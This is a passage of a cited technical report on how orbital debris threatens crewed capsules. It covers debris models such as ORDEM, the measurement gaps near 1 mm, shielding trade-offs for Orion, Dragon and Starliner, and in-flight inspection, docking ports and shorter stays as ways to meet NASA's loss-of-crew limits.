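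ESA based its view partly on the Long Duration Exposure Facility, a NASA satellite that collected impacts from 1984 to 1990. In 2008 an ESA study attributed bursts of hits on the satellite to trails of dust from solid rocket motors. Both findings could be right, because launches have used fewer such motors since the 1990s. Neither shows how much millimetre-sized slag is in orbit, because the satellite's bursts came from dust and the Shuttle's windows mostly recorded particles smaller than 0.3 mm.

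### Later versions of ORDEM

NASA released ORDEM 3.1 in 2019, with newer measurements and a revised treatment of three large clouds of fragments. Early in 2022, ORDEM 3.2 added the fragments of Cosmos 1408, the satellite that Russia destroyed in its 2021 weapons test. To release it quickly, NASA left the other debris populations as they were in 3.1, according to NASA's *ORDEM 3.2*. Version 3.2 was still current in 2025, when NASA was finishing ORDEM 4.0.

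The main change in ORDEM 4.0 is that it models debris as cylinders, ranging from long rods to flat discs. Every earlier version used spheres, which NASA's reviewers had repeatedly criticised as a major limitation. The cylinders' proportions are based largely on fragments of DebriSat, a mock satellite built for a laboratory impact test. Shape matters because a rod that strikes end-on concentrates its mass on a smaller area than a flake that lands flat. Analysts will need new ballistic limit equations for these shapes, but tests are difficult because experimenters cannot control the angle at which a rod or disc hits the target and can only record it with cameras.

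ORDEM 4.0 also adds a separate density class for titanium and similar materials, because NASA found traces of titanium on Shuttle surfaces. It adds another for carbon-fibre plastic, which is common in modern satellites. The model includes five large satellite constellations and assumes that operators will successfully dispose of 99% of those satellites at the end of their lives. If they dispose of fewer, future debris will exceed the forecast.

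Matney and colleagues expect these changes to make risk assessments much more accurate. The changes may raise or lower the calculated risk for a particular capsule.

### Why millimetre-sized debris is so uncertain

The choice of debris model matters more than the software that uses it. With a debris model from 1991, predictions from Bumper and five other codes agreed to within about 5% on how many particles would penetrate the cube's double wall. With ORDEM 2000, the highest prediction was nearly twice the lowest. But when Christiansen and colleagues kept Bumper and replaced the 1991 model with ORDEM 3.0, the expected number of penetrations fell by a factor of 19.

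The models differ so much partly because no instrument measures every size well. These are the main sources of data for low orbits in ORDEM 4.0:

| Size of debris | Source |
|---|---|
| Over 10 cm | Space Surveillance Network |
| Over about 5.5 mm | Haystack radar in Massachusetts |
| About 3 to 8 mm | Goldstone radar in California |
| 0.3 to 1 mm | Shuttle radiators, 1995 to 2011 |
| 0.01 to 0.3 mm | Shuttle windows, 1995 to 2011 |

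The table has a gap between 1 mm and about 3 mm. Data are scarce even at 1 mm, because the Shuttle's radiators and windows took far fewer large hits than small ones. Matney and colleagues state that the uncertainty is highest near 1 mm, which is also the most critical size for spacecraft. No comparable surface has collected impacts since the Shuttle retired, so NASA has had to reanalyse the same marks with better methods.

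The gap in direct evidence is largest between 600 and 1,000 km, where many satellites operate. The station orbits lower, at altitudes the Shuttle visited regularly, so analysts have direct evidence of the debris there, though most of that evidence is at least fifteen years old. They also have the fabric cover that returned from the station, which NASA will use to check ORDEM 4.0.

NASA OIG's *NASA’s Efforts to Mitigate the Risks Posed by Orbital Debris* (2021) concluded that the lack of data meant NASA risked protecting its spacecraft too little or too much. Radar time was shrinking because of funding problems, broken equipment and competition from other users. NASA had also tried to measure debris of 3 mm and smaller, but some missions had failed and others had lost their funding. The auditors recommended that NASA prioritize these measurements. NASA only partly agreed, and the auditors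 found that its response lacked urgency.

Radar coverage has had further setbacks since then. In September 2025 Goldstone's main antenna rotated too far and went out of service for repairs, according to Orbital Debris Quarterly News' *MACS HTV-X3 Technology Demonstration Mission Preparation* (2026). Earlier that year NASA had stopped regular observations between 500 and 584 km, because working Starlink satellites overloaded the receiver and looked like small debris. The Haystack radar has detected a new cloud of debris below 500 km since mid-2024. NASA does not know where the cloud came from, and no recorded breakup matches it.

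Uncertainty in the debris estimate makes the LOC value uncertain too. In 2017 a member of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel gave the example of an overall risk calculated at 1 in 300 that could statistically vary between 1 in 140 and 1 in 1,200 (panel minutes, quoted in Bergin, *ASAP still has concerns over Commercial Crew LOC risks*). At the high-risk end of that range, the capsule would fail even NASA's threshold of 1 in 150, while at the low-risk end it would be more than four times as safe as the requirement.

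The panel member did not say how likely the true value was to lie within the range. If the range covers the middle 90% of a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve that analysts often use for small probabilities, the mean is about 1 in 330, reasonably close to the quoted 1 in 300. On that assumption, even when a capsule's mean estimate meets the requirement, there is about a 1 in 4 chance that its true risk is worse than 1 in 270, and about a 6% chance that it is worse than 1 in 150. The difference between estimates of 1 in 260 and 1 in 280 is tiny compared with this uncertainty, although only the second meets the requirement.

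### Attempts to measure the missing sizes

While SpaceX and Boeing were working towards certification, NASA tried to improve the model for their capsules. SpaceNews reported in late 2017 that the agency was using experiments on the station and on Dragon cargo capsules. Dragons return to Earth, so specialists can cut samples from their heat protection and look for traces of whatever hit them. Matney and colleagues report that the method works for identifying the particles. Calculating a flux from the number of marks is harder, because the station shields parts of a docked capsule and the result depends on the capsule's orientation and on where specialists take the samples.

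NASA is also preparing a dedicated sensor with JAXA, the Japanese space agency. The Multi-layer Acoustic & Conductive-grid Sensor (MACS) has four layers. The first is a thin film with a grid of conducting lines, which measures a particle's size. Behind it are two plastic films and a foam panel, all fitted with acoustic sensors that record when and where the particle passes through, so analysts can calculate its speed and direction. The foam panel also measures the energy of the impact. Analysts can use the energy and speed to calculate the particle's mass, then divide the mass by its volume to get its density, which ORDEM 2000 left out.

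Between 2021 and 2023, NASA fired 168 projectiles at a prototype of MACS. The projectiles were 0.2 to 1.76 mm across and made of materials from plastic to copper, and most travelled at 5 to 7 km/s. The team completed an engineering model in September 2025 and finished its design assessments in March 2026. It is now building the unit that will fly on HTV-X3, a Japanese cargo ship that JAXA tentatively plans to launch in September 2027. After the ship leaves the station, MACS will operate for up to six months at altitudes of up to 450 km.

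This flight will test the sensor but probably won't improve the estimates much. The engineering model has a detection area of 0.34 square metres. If particles hit it as often as they hit the fabric cover on the station, it would record about one impact in six months large enough to leave a comparable mark. Most particles that leave such marks are smaller than 1 mm. The ship will also stay below the main gap in the data, which starts at 600 km. NASA and JAXA hope that a successful test will lead to a later mission at those altitudes.

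Measuring how debris forms could also help. In *A modest proposal for orbital debris modeling*, Puckett (2026) suggests blowing up a used rocket stage in a very low orbit while several small satellites observe it from different angles. The fragments and the satellites would fall back to Earth within days. Breakup models currently rely on laboratory tests and on accidental explosions, which radars usually detect only after the cloud has formed. Fragments between 1 mm and 10 cm are the least completely measured. The experiment would show how many small fragments one kind of explosion produces, but engineers would still need sensors in orbit to find out how many reach the station.

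## How far design can reduce the debris risk

Engineers cannot change how many particles cross a capsule's orbit, but they can change how many of those particles would do serious harm. Some danger remains whatever they do. In 2017 William Gerstenmaier, then NASA's head of human exploration, told a conference that "we're going to be flying with some risk, no matter how hard we try", Fox Business reports. That only means the risk can't fall to zero. Calling the remaining debris risk "irreducible" is a stronger claim, and it could mean any of these:

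- No design could lower the risk.
- No design could lower it within the vehicle's mass, cost and schedule.
- No design could lower it while the mission stays the same.

SpaceX and Boeing both made their capsules better protected for the same 210-day stay, so design can lower the risk even when the mission doesn't change. Mass, cost and schedule best explain why the risk isn't lowered further. Each improvement adds more weight and removes less risk than the last, so at some point a program stops. The mission still matters, because a capsule that must stay docked for months needs much better protection than one that can leave.

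### How a shield stops a particle

The outer sheet of a Whipple shield breaks an incoming particle into fragments, so the wall behind it takes many weak impacts over a wide area instead of one strong impact. Engineers can also hang fabric between the sheet and the wall to break up and slow the fragments further.

*Orion Meteoroid and Debris Analysis with a Single Kevlar® Layer Enhancement* (Miller and Deighton, 2021) describes tests of this kind of shield for Orion's service module, the section that carries the capsule's engines and propellant. In one target, a 1.3 mm aluminium sheet represented a radiator panel. An insulation blanket with one layer of Kevlar hung 10 cm behind the sheet, and a 2 mm titanium plate representing a propellant tank stood 22 cm behind the sheet. An aluminium sphere 5.6 mm across, fired head-on at 6.9 km/s, left no crater in the titanium.

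By Christiansen's rule of thumb, a solid aluminium plate would have to be more than 22 mm thick to stop that sphere, and would weigh about 60 kg per square metre. The sheet, blanket and titanium together weigh about 13 kg per square metre. Orion needs a radiator, insulation and a tank wall anyway, so only the Kevlar is added for impacts, and it weighs about 0.23 kg per square metre.

The same target did much worse against steel. A steel sphere 3.6 mm across made a crater 1.6 mm deep in the 2 mm plate, even though it weighed less than the aluminium sphere. NASA counts any crater deeper than 0.4 mm in that part of the tank as a failure.

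Orion's designers also placed Kevlar directly over the tanks, with soft foam between them. The Kevlar stretches as it catches the fragments, and the foam gives it room to move without damaging the tank. Bohl and colleagues rated this arrangement 2.5 times better than a double aluminium wall of the same mass.

Stopping the fragments before they reach the cabin matters because they can do more than make a hole. According to the National Academies' *Protecting the Space Station from Meteoroids and Orbital Debris* (1997), a penetrating particle also knocks pieces off the inside of the wall. These pieces are slower than the particle but can be much larger, and they can injure the crew or burn. A very large hole can start a crack that tears the whole module apart.

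### Why each improvement costs more

A thicker shield stops larger particles, but its mass grows faster than the size of the particle it can stop. Stopping a particle twice as wide takes a rear wall 2.8 times as thick, according to the equation for Whipple shields. The outer sheet may also have to be thicker to break up the larger particle. Widening the gap between the sheet and the wall adds less mass but also helps less, and the gap is limited because the capsule has to fit on its rocket.

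Larger particles are so much rarer that the first improvements still remove a lot of risk for the mass they add. By the earlier calculation from the benchmark cube, a rear wall 38% thicker would halve the number of dangerous hits. If this reduces the risk in orbit from 0.34% to 0.17%, halving it again would take another 53% of the wall's original thickness but remove only 0.085 percentage points. Each kilogram added in the second step would therefore remove about a third as much risk as in the first.

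The shield may need to be thicker than that estimate suggests. Bohl and colleagues used a rule that the mass of the particle a shield can stop is roughly proportional to the shield's thickness. By that rule, halving the number of dangerous hits requires almost doubling the thickness. They also found that equations developed for standard shields gave rough results at best for Orion's, so designers need impact tests to find out which figure is more accurate.

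### Surfaces that are hard to shield

This arithmetic assumes that engineers can put a shield where they want one. On a capsule, some of the most vulnerable surfaces have to be on the outside:

- Thermal tiles face the hot gas during re-entry. A sheet in front of them would have to come off first, and a sheet that stuck could endanger the crew.
- Windows have to stay transparent.
- Radiators have to face open space to get rid of heat. Orion's engineers instead thickened the outward side of the coolant lines.
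- Parachute covers have to come away cleanly at the right moment, which is harder if they are heavy or bulky.

The large heat shield on the base is easier to protect because the module behind it can cover it in orbit, and the capsule discards that module before re-entry. Orion's designers extended the service module's outer wall forward over the edge of the heat shield. This left only a narrow strip at the shoulder partly exposed, and they made the heat shield thicker there. The tiles around the sides have no similar cover.

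In one assessment by Bohl and colleagues, the tiles contributed a loss-of-crew risk of 1 in 2,561, which was 86% of the total of about 1 in 2,200 for the ten listed components. The propellant tanks, the next largest item, contributed 1 in 42,827. Making the other nine components invulnerable would have improved the total only to 1 in 2,561, while halving the risk from the tiles alone would have improved it to about 1 in 3,850.

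The designers adjusted the thickness of the tiles and the panels beneath them. They also put inner housings behind the tiles around thrusters and star trackers, the cameras a spacecraft uses to find its orientation. These housings would resist the heat if an impact damaged the tiles. Such measures reduce the harm from a hit without putting anything in front of the tiles.

### What SpaceX and Boeing did

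Program officials told GAO that both companies added debris shielding to improve their LOC values. GAO does not give the shielding's weight or the LOC values before and after it was added, so the size of the improvement is unclear. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel also reported in January 2018 that NASA and the companies had put resources into making the capsules more resistant to impacts.

A year earlier, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel had written in its *Annual Report for 2016* (2017) that there "may be a limit" to what design alone could achieve. The designs were still changing, and the panel did not identify a physical limit. It had also heard that further changes to the spacecraft might be needed to reach 1 in 270.

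Money and time would have limited those changes. The companies had fixed-price contracts, so each had to pay for the shielding it needed to meet the existing requirement. If NASA wanted more protection, it would have to change the requirement and probably pay for the work. According to GAO, all changes to NASA's requirements had together added about $191 million to Boeing's development contract and $91 million to SpaceX's by April 2018. NASA had booked Soyuz seats only until November 2019, so a major redesign could have left it without a way to send astronauts to the station.

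The panel warned NASA against letting acceptable risk become "the best we can do given the constraints". It was discussing hazards in the companies' launch systems, but the warning also applies to debris. A program may stop adding protection because of its budget and schedule, but that does not mean the remaining risk is low enough.

### Orion's debris limits

Orion's designers had separate debris-risk limits for each type of mission. NASA later tightened the limits for station flights and short trips to the Moon. The calculated values below come from Bohl and colleagues, who used the older ORDEM 2000 model.

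| Mission | Original LOC limit | Later limit | Calculated LOC risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Station, 210 days | 1 in 800 | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 1,208 |
| Lunar sortie, about three weeks | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,400 | 1 in 2,822 |
| Lunar outpost, up to 225 days | 1 in 500 | None set | 1 in 536 |

The station design only just met its limit of 1 in 1,200. NASA also limited the risk of an impact ending a station mission early to 1 in 160, and the calculated value was exactly 1 in 160. The values probably match so closely because the engineers were designing to meet the limits and had little reason to add weight after that. They ranked each part of the vehicle by the risk it contributed, then added protection where it helped most and looked for places where they could remove it.

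Bohl and colleagues also varied the shielding by destination. Fabric blankets would line most of the service module's outer wall on station missions, but not on missions to the Moon, because they judged the plain Whipple shield adequate in the milder lunar environment.

Orion's 1 in 1,208 and the 1 in 200 for SpaceX and Boeing measure different risks, so the gap between them does not show that the two companies could have done much better. Orion's value covers only impacts, not every hazard of the mission. The analysts also assumed that the crew could take refuge on the station if damage made their capsule unsafe for re-entry, and they counted such damage as the loss of a mission, not of a crew. The plan included inspecting the tiles late in the mission.

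The lunar outpost missions show how much this assumption could matter. They lasted about as long as station missions and had a lower calculated risk of ending early (1 in 259 instead of 1 in 160), but the risk to the crew was more than twice as high. The outpost design had fewer blankets, but the crew also had no station to shelter in, so the analysts counted all damage that would kill them on the way home.

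### Trading protection for weight

Later changes to Orion's service module are further evidence that weight, more than physics, determined how much protection the capsule carried. Early designs had up to five layers of Kevlar in the module's insulation. NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA), which supplies the module, reduced this to two layers for the second and third missions, then planned to use one from the fourth, Artemis IV. One layer weighs about 8 kg if it covers all 35 square metres of the module's exposed surface, so the agencies were giving up protection to save tens of kilograms at most.

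A test team fired 52 projectiles at five versions of the shielding to find out whether one layer would be enough. Miller and Deighton then recalculated the loss-of-crew risk for a 14-day mission in a high orbit around the Moon. It was a little less than half the value the agencies had assumed when they began considering the change.

| What counts as a failure | Assumed LOC risk | LOC risk after tests |
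|---|---|---|
| Any damage to a tank or pipe (ESA) | 1 in 1,288 | 1 in 3,152 |
| Damage beyond a set depth (NASA) | 1 in 7,437 | 1 in 17,507 |

The tests showed that the shielding was better than the analysts had assumed, but the shielding itself had not become twice as good. Removing a layer of Kevlar still added some risk, which Miller and Deighton judged acceptable. By ESA's standard, the estimated risk behind the radiators rose from 1 in 13,257 to 1 in 10,312, while the risk at the rear of the module fell sharply. Nearly all the shots were at about 7 km/s, much slower than a typical meteoroid, and Miller and Deighton wanted more work on higher speeds.

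The choice between the two standards made more difference than the tests did. With the revised equations, NASA's rule gives less than a fifth of the risk that ESA's rule gives for the same shielding. A lower LOC estimate can therefore come from a stronger shield, better knowledge of an existing shield or a more lenient definition of failure, but only a stronger shield makes the crew safer. Any improvement in the commercial capsules' LOC values is also hard to interpret, because NASA and the companies were studying how much damage the capsules could tolerate while they were adding shielding.

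### Leaving low orbit early

On a lunar mission, Orion can also reduce its debris risk by leaving low orbit. NASA decided in 2016 that Orion's first crewed flight, now called Artemis II, would spend about 3 hours in low orbit and then 24 hours in a much higher one. The crew could test the life-support system there, away from most debris, before committing to the trip around the Moon.

That plan relied on a large new upper stage, which would have held Orion in a circular orbit 185 km up, below the main bands of debris. When delays to the new rocket configuration threatened the launch date, NASA switched to a smaller stage that could not reach that orbit with Orion. Craig, Berry and colleagues explain in *NASA Exploration Mission 2 Mission Design* that Orion would instead start in an elongated orbit reaching about 1,800 km and pass through the debris bands several times. The main concern was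 a hit on the upper stage while Orion still needed it. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel reported that NASA had recently found this stage could tolerate impacts better than the agency had thought.

The planners could reduce the exposure by leaving after one orbit instead of two, but the crew would have less time to check the spacecraft. They could regain that time by stretching the single orbit to more than 5,000 km. Craig and colleagues calculated that this would take over 770 kg of extra propellant from the upper stage and about 200 kg from Orion. It would also leave fewer possible launch dates. The team noted that the crew might need only a little over an hour for the checks if everything went well, which would make the shorter option easier.

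Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026 for a flight of about nine days (Stahl, 2026, *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?*) and splashed down on 10 April. NASA had named impacts as one of the mission's most significant risks, according to Newswav's *Is Artemis 2 Too Risky for Astronauts?*. In 2017, industry officials told Fox Business that NASA's design guidance for the capsule on this flight was a loss-of-crew risk of 1 in 240, excluding launch. That risk is higher than the commercial requirement allows for a mission more than twenty times as long, but the guidance covered the hazards of a trip to the Moon as well as debris.

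Lockheed Martin, which builds Orion, still describes the capsule's protection as a compromise. Mike Heckwolf, the company's risk integrator for Orion, said engineers had optimized the materials and their thicknesses for impact protection and "risk balancing" (Starlust's *Could a meteor storm delay NASA’s Artemis IV Moon landing?*).

Leaving early does little to reduce the risk from meteoroids. For Artemis I, the uncrewed flight around the Moon in 2022, meteoroids accounted for 80 to 90% of the craters that NASA's model predicted in Orion's tiles, and debris accounted for the rest (Deighton, Christiansen and colleagues, 2023, *Orion Artemis I As Flown MMOD Analysis*).

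### Why a station capsule has to stay

Dragon and Starliner cannot avoid the debris in this way, because the crew may need their capsule at any moment. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel reported in January 2018 that NASA estimated the chance of having to evacuate the station at about 1 in 60 per year. That is about 1 in 104 over a 210-day mission.

A capsule that just meets its limits has a 1 in 333 risk of losing its crew to everything that can go wrong in orbit, including debris. NASA could avoid some of that risk by sending the capsule away for the length of the mission, but the crew would then have a 1 in 104 chance of needing a lifeboat and not having one. Some crews might survive by closing hatches and waiting for help, but sending the capsule away would probably still make them less safe.

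NASA could instead shorten each stay. Suppose a 210-day mission has a risk of 0.2% from launch and re-entry and 0.17% in orbit, which together just meet the requirement of 1 in 270. Cutting the stay to 105 days halves the risk in orbit and improves the LOC value to about 1 in 351. But NASA would then need two missions to keep a crew aboard for the same 210 days, and the combined risk of losing a crew would be 0.57%, more than 50% higher than the 0.37% for a single long mission.

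### Who controls the amount of debris

The remaining way to reduce the risk is to reduce the debris itself, which no vehicle program can do. Satellite operators decide whether to remove their old spacecraft, regulators decide what to require of those operators, and governments decide whether to test weapons on satellites. SpaceX and Boeing, for example, could not have stopped Russia from destroying Cosmos 1408.

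In its January 2018 report, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel noted that companies planned constellations of hundreds or thousands of satellites. It recommended that the National Space Council, which coordinates US space policy, put one agency in charge of preventing new debris and reducing the danger from existing debris. It also called for better tracking and traffic management. These measures could prevent collisions between large objects that would create many thousands of new fragments, but they would not help a capsule avoid a millimetre-sized fragment.

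Any benefit from reducing the amount of debris in orbit would depend on other countries and would probably come too late for a capsule already in development. If debris poses twice as much risk as meteoroids at the station's altitude, as Liou estimated, halving the debris would reduce the total impact risk by a third, and removing all of it would still leave the third that comes from meteoroids.

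## Inspection and other measures taken in flight

NASA was counting on inspection, the choice of docking port and shorter stays to reduce the mission's loss-of-crew risk from 1 in 200 to 1 in 270. Bergin reported in 2017 that, two years after NASA made that commitment, the Commercial Crew Program was still studying such measures and both companies' estimates were still "somewhat worse" than the targets.

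NASA calls these measures operational mitigations. Some have nothing to do with debris. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel mentions, for example, rules against launching when the weather would make an abort dangerous. But debris was the largest risk, so most of the improvement had to come from inspection and other measures against impacts.

### How inspection can lower the risk

Inspecting a vehicle for debris damage helps only if the crew has time to act between an impact and its consequences. A particle that bursts a pressurised tank may do all its harm within a second. A pit in the heat shield, however, is harmless until re-entry, so a crew that knows about it can come home in another vehicle.

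The share of the impact risk that inspection removes is f × d × r:

- f is the share of fatal damage that stays latent, meaning that it does no harm until the capsule leaves.
- d is the chance that inspectors find the damage and recognise how serious it is.
- r is the chance that the crew then gets home safely some other way.

The following figures are illustrative. To get from 1 in 200 to 1 in 270, a mission has to cut its total risk by 26%, or its risk in orbit by about 43% if launch and re-entry together account for exactly 1 in 500. Suppose that all the risk in orbit comes from impacts, that inspectors find 80% of latent damage, and that the crew survives in 90% of the cases where they find it. Inspection then removes 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of the latent risk, so f, the latent share of the risk in orbit, has to be about 0.6.

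The result depends heavily on how good the inspectors are. In this table r stays at 0.9.

| Chance of detection (d) | f needed to reach 1 in 270 | Mission LOC value if f is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 1 in 282 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 1 in 270 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 1 in 248 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 1 in 239 |
| 0.4 | Impossible | 1 in 230 |

If inspectors miss more than about half of the latent damage, inspection alone can't close the gap. The requirement is also harder to meet if impacts cause only part of the risk in orbit. If they cause 80% of it, f has to be 0.75 even with a detection rate of 0.8.

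An f of 0.6 is plausible for a docked capsule. The crew spends most of the mission in the station, so a hole in the capsule will seldom kill anyone at once unless a tank bursts or air escapes through an open hatch. Damage to thermal tiles, which is mostly latent, dominated Orion's calculated risk. Dragon and Starliner have different layouts, though, so their values could be higher or lower. Sensors can also detect some latent damage without cameras, such as a leak of propellant or air.

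The value of r depends on the crew having somewhere to wait. NASA spokesperson Stephanie Shierholz said in 2020 that the station could support a stranded crew "indefinitely" while NASA and its partners found another way home, according to Business Insider's *Before 2 astronauts can return to Earth via SpaceX's Crew Dragon capsule*. The crews of Soyuz MS-22 and China's Shenzhou-20 later came home in other vehicles after their own were damaged.

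A stranded crew has no safe lifeboat while it waits for a replacement vehicle. NASA estimates a 1 in 60 chance per year of having to evacuate the station, so a crew that waits six months has a 0.8% chance of needing a lifeboat. That reduces r only slightly, so an r of 0.9 also allows for other problems, such as trouble with the replacement. Detection is the less certain part of the estimate.

### Surveys of Crew Dragon

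In 2020, NASA surveyed Crew Dragon's thermal protection during Demo-2, the capsule's first flight with astronauts aboard. Dragon docked on 31 May and left on 1 August. On 23 July, ground controllers moved Canadarm2, the station's robotic arm, to a fixture on the Harmony module and took out Dextre, a two-armed robot that the arm can carry. They did the survey the next day, according to NASA's *ISS Daily Summary Report* (2020).

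The survey was mainly meant to check the heat shield on the capsule's base. Part of the shield is behind the trunk, a hollow cylinder that carries Dragon's solar cells and separates before re-entry. Business Insider suggested that cameras could see the heat shield because the trunk is hollow. Shierholz said only that the trunk does not cover the thermal protection completely, that the survey could inspect the exposed areas, and that NASA could look further if it found damage to the trunk.

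Checking the trunk is a sensible way to look for hidden damage because a particle that comes through its wall leaves a hole, although one that flies in through the open end would not.

A rough VoiceTube transcript of a video about preparing a Dragon for its return describes two more checks. Controllers looked closely at the solar cells on the trunk, and the crew took detailed photos of the windows for analysts to compare with prelaunch photos.

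Shierholz said SpaceX was responsible for reviewing images and running analyses to make sure the capsule was safe to return after it undocked. If the survey had found serious damage, NASA and SpaceX would have kept the crew on the station. Her account leaves unclear which of them makes the final decision while the capsule is still docked.

Little information about these surveys is public. NASA's daily report lists the Demo-2 survey as complete but gives neither its results nor the resolution of the images. The accounts of Demo-2 also don't show how often NASA surveys a capsule on a normal mission, which lasts about three times as long as Demo-2 did. Without this information, nobody outside NASA and SpaceX can estimate d well.

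The timing of the survey sets an upper limit on d. Demo-2 spent 62 days at the station, and the last 8 came after the survey. If impacts are equally likely every day, about 13% of the damage would have occurred too late for even perfect cameras to find. On a 210-day stay, a survey 8 days before departure would miss only about 4%.

A survey near the end of the mission also can't help a crew that has to leave early. This adds little risk if the early departure and the damage to the capsule have unrelated causes, because both are rare. However, a cloud of new debris could cause both. After Russia's weapons test in November 2021, the hatches between some of the station's modules stayed closed for two days, according to NASA's *ISS Daily Summary Report* (2021). A crew fleeing such a cloud might have no time to find out whether debris had hit their capsule.

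### What cameras can miss

*SpaceX Dragon Spacecraft Post Flight MMOD Inspection Campaign* (Hyde, Christiansen and colleagues, 2023) describes what inspectors found on the earlier cargo version of Dragon after each of its 20 flights to the station. The inspectors shone a flashlight almost parallel to the surface, which makes pits easier to see, and searched with a magnifying glass. They then examined suspicious marks under a microscope and measured their depth. The capsules had spent a total of about a year and a half docked, and the inspectors found 315 impacts. On the material that covers the capsule's sides, they could usually find marks as small as about 1 mm wide.

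That is about one impact every two days. At the same rate, a capsule would collect about 100 marks in 210 days, nearly all of them harmless. A survey in orbit only has to find the rare dangerous one.

Large marks should be much easier to see. In tests by Hyde and colleagues, particles made marks about ten times their width in the covering on Dragon's sides, and about eleven times their width in the heat shield material. The largest mark on the sides was 4.8 mm across, and they estimated that a steel particle less than half a millimetre wide had made it. A 1 mm particle would therefore leave a mark about 1 cm across. A mark of that size could show up in the camera images even if most of the marks that inspectors find on the ground did not.

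However, a mark's width is a poor guide to its depth, which is what matters for a heat shield. One mark from a 2016 flight and another from a 2018 flight were both about 2.5 mm across, but the first was 2.07 mm deep and the second only 0.43 mm. Inspectors could not measure the depth of about 30% of the marks, even with the capsule in front of them. Analysts who have only pictures from orbit may therefore misjudge the depth of a mark they find.

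They could also mistake harmless marks for impacts. Hyde and colleagues had to rule out tool marks and scratches from handling, and usually rejected a few more suspected impacts after comparing them with preflight photos. In orbit, a false alarm could lead NASA to give up a sound capsule and leave its crew waiting for another.

Inspection also depends on equipment that is old and exposed to debris. Canadarm2 was launched in 2001 and designed to last 15 years. *Canada and the International Space Station Program* (Marceau, Braithwaite and colleagues, 2025) reports wear in the mechanisms and cables that the arm uses for gripping. Spacewalkers lubricated the gripping mechanisms in 2015 and replaced one in 2017. Controllers run most of the arm's work from the ground, so a survey takes little of the crew's time, but it competes with other jobs. The station's Canadian robots were as busy in 2024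 as in any earlier year.

During one routine inspection, the Canadian Space Agency and NASA found that something had made a hole about 5 mm wide in the station's robotic arm. The damage was limited to a small part of one boom and its thermal blanket, and the arm kept working normally. A hit on a joint or a camera could have been more serious.

### The Shuttle's late inspections

NASA inspected the Shuttle more thoroughly in flight after the loss of Columbia in 2003. Foam from the fuel tank had made a hole in Columbia's wing during launch, and nobody inspected the wing in orbit. On later flights, crews scanned the wings' leading edges and the nose with cameras and laser sensors on a boom about 15 m long. They did this the day after launch to look for damage from the ascent, and again near the end of the flight to look for damage from meteoroids and debris. The sensors could detect damage a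 few millimetres across.

Shuttle crews usually made the late inspection after leaving the station, a day or two before landing, to leave little time for further impacts. Before docking, the Shuttle also did a slow backflip so that astronauts on the station could photograph the tiles on its underside with telephoto lenses.

A Shuttle crew also had more ways to respond. In 2005 a spacewalker removed two strips of filler that were sticking out between the tiles, and later crews carried materials for repairing tiles and wing panels. For the 2009 flight to Hubble, whose crew could not have taken refuge on the station, NASA had a second Shuttle ready on another launch pad.

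The station's arm and cameras give NASA some of the same abilities for Crew Dragon, but the accounts of Demo-2 include no mention of laser scans or repairs. These are less necessary for Dragon in some ways, because it is much smaller, the trunk covers most of its main heat shield until shortly before re-entry, and its crew can wait aboard the station. The Shuttle's results can't show that inspectors would find 80% of the latent damage on a Dragon, because the sensors and surfaces were different.

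### Sending astronauts to look

A spacewalker can get closer to a suspicious mark and see it from several angles, but spacewalks carry their own risks, as the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel had warned NASA.

An astronaut inspecting a capsule on a spacewalk could accidentally damage its heat protection. NASA's *Significant Incidents and Close Calls in Human Spaceflight* (2024) lists earlier spacewalk accidents. In 1990, spacewalkers at the Russian station Mir damaged the airlock hatch by mistake. It would not close, so they had to come in through a backup airlock. In 1991, a spacewalker at Mir kicked off an antenna, and no one noticed until a later spacewalk. Later that year, on a Shuttle flight, a metal bar in an astronaut's glove punctured the glove and bruised the hand.

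In January 2018 the panel reported that problems with the spacesuits had already limited maintenance work outside the station, though it saw no clear sign that they were getting worse. It expected the station to need more spacewalks for repairs as its equipment aged.

If a spacewalk had a 1 in 5,000 chance (an invented figure) of killing an astronaut, it would add 0.02 percentage points of risk and cancel about 15% of the reduction needed to reach 1 in 270. A spacewalk might be worthwhile after cameras have found a worrying mark, because the capsule is then much more likely than usual to be unsafe. It makes less sense as a routine check when a robotic arm can be used to inspect the capsule without sending anyone outside.

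### Docking port and orientation

A capsule's docking port and orientation determine which of its surfaces face the most debris. Hyde and colleagues explain that the cargo Dragons were attached to a port on the Earth-facing side of the station. The side of the capsule that heats up less during re-entry, which could better withstand a hit, faced forward, towards more debris, while the side that heats up most faced backwards.

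Crew capsules have fewer options because only two of the station's ports fit Crew Dragon and Starliner (NASASpaceflight, 2021). Both are on the Harmony module, one at the front and one on top. When a capsule is docked at the front port, its base points in the direction of flight. At the top port, its base points away from the Earth and one side faces forward.

NASA's benchmark cube gives a rough idea of the difference. With ORDEM 3.0, the front face took about 54% of the debris penetrations, while the face pointing away from the Earth is exposed mainly to meteoroids. Moving a capsule from the front port to the top one would therefore protect its base from most debris but expose one of its sides. Dragon's trunk already covers most of the base, so the front port could be safer for the less protected sides. A real assessment would also need to include the shelter the station provides.

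Traffic may matter more than debris when NASA chooses a port. In July 2021, four astronauts took less than an hour to move their Dragon from the front port to the top one, freeing the front port for an uncrewed Starliner test flight (PublicNow, 2021). NASA could consider which port is safer when both are free, but during busy periods it has to use whichever is available.

### Shorter stays

Shortening the stay is the most certain way to reduce the estimated risk of a single mission, because it does not depend on a camera finding damage. NASA would have to cut a 210-day stay to about 119 days to remove 43% of the risk in orbit.

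The drawback is again the extra launches and landings needed to keep a crew on the station all year. Each 119-day mission would meet the target of 1 in 270, but the annual risk of losing a crew would rise from 0.87% to 1.13%.

Shorter stays make sense only if NASA also accepts having fewer people on the station. Otherwise, they lower the risk that NASA reports for each mission but increase the risk of the program as a whole.

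### Whether to count these measures

The disagreement among NASA officials that GAO found in 2018 involved four planned assessments:

| Assessment | LOC limit | Counts operational mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Agency certification review | 1 in 150 | Yes |
| Commercial Crew Program office | 1 in 270 | No |
| Contracting officer | 1 in 270 | No |
| Program's chief safety officer | 1 in 200 | No |

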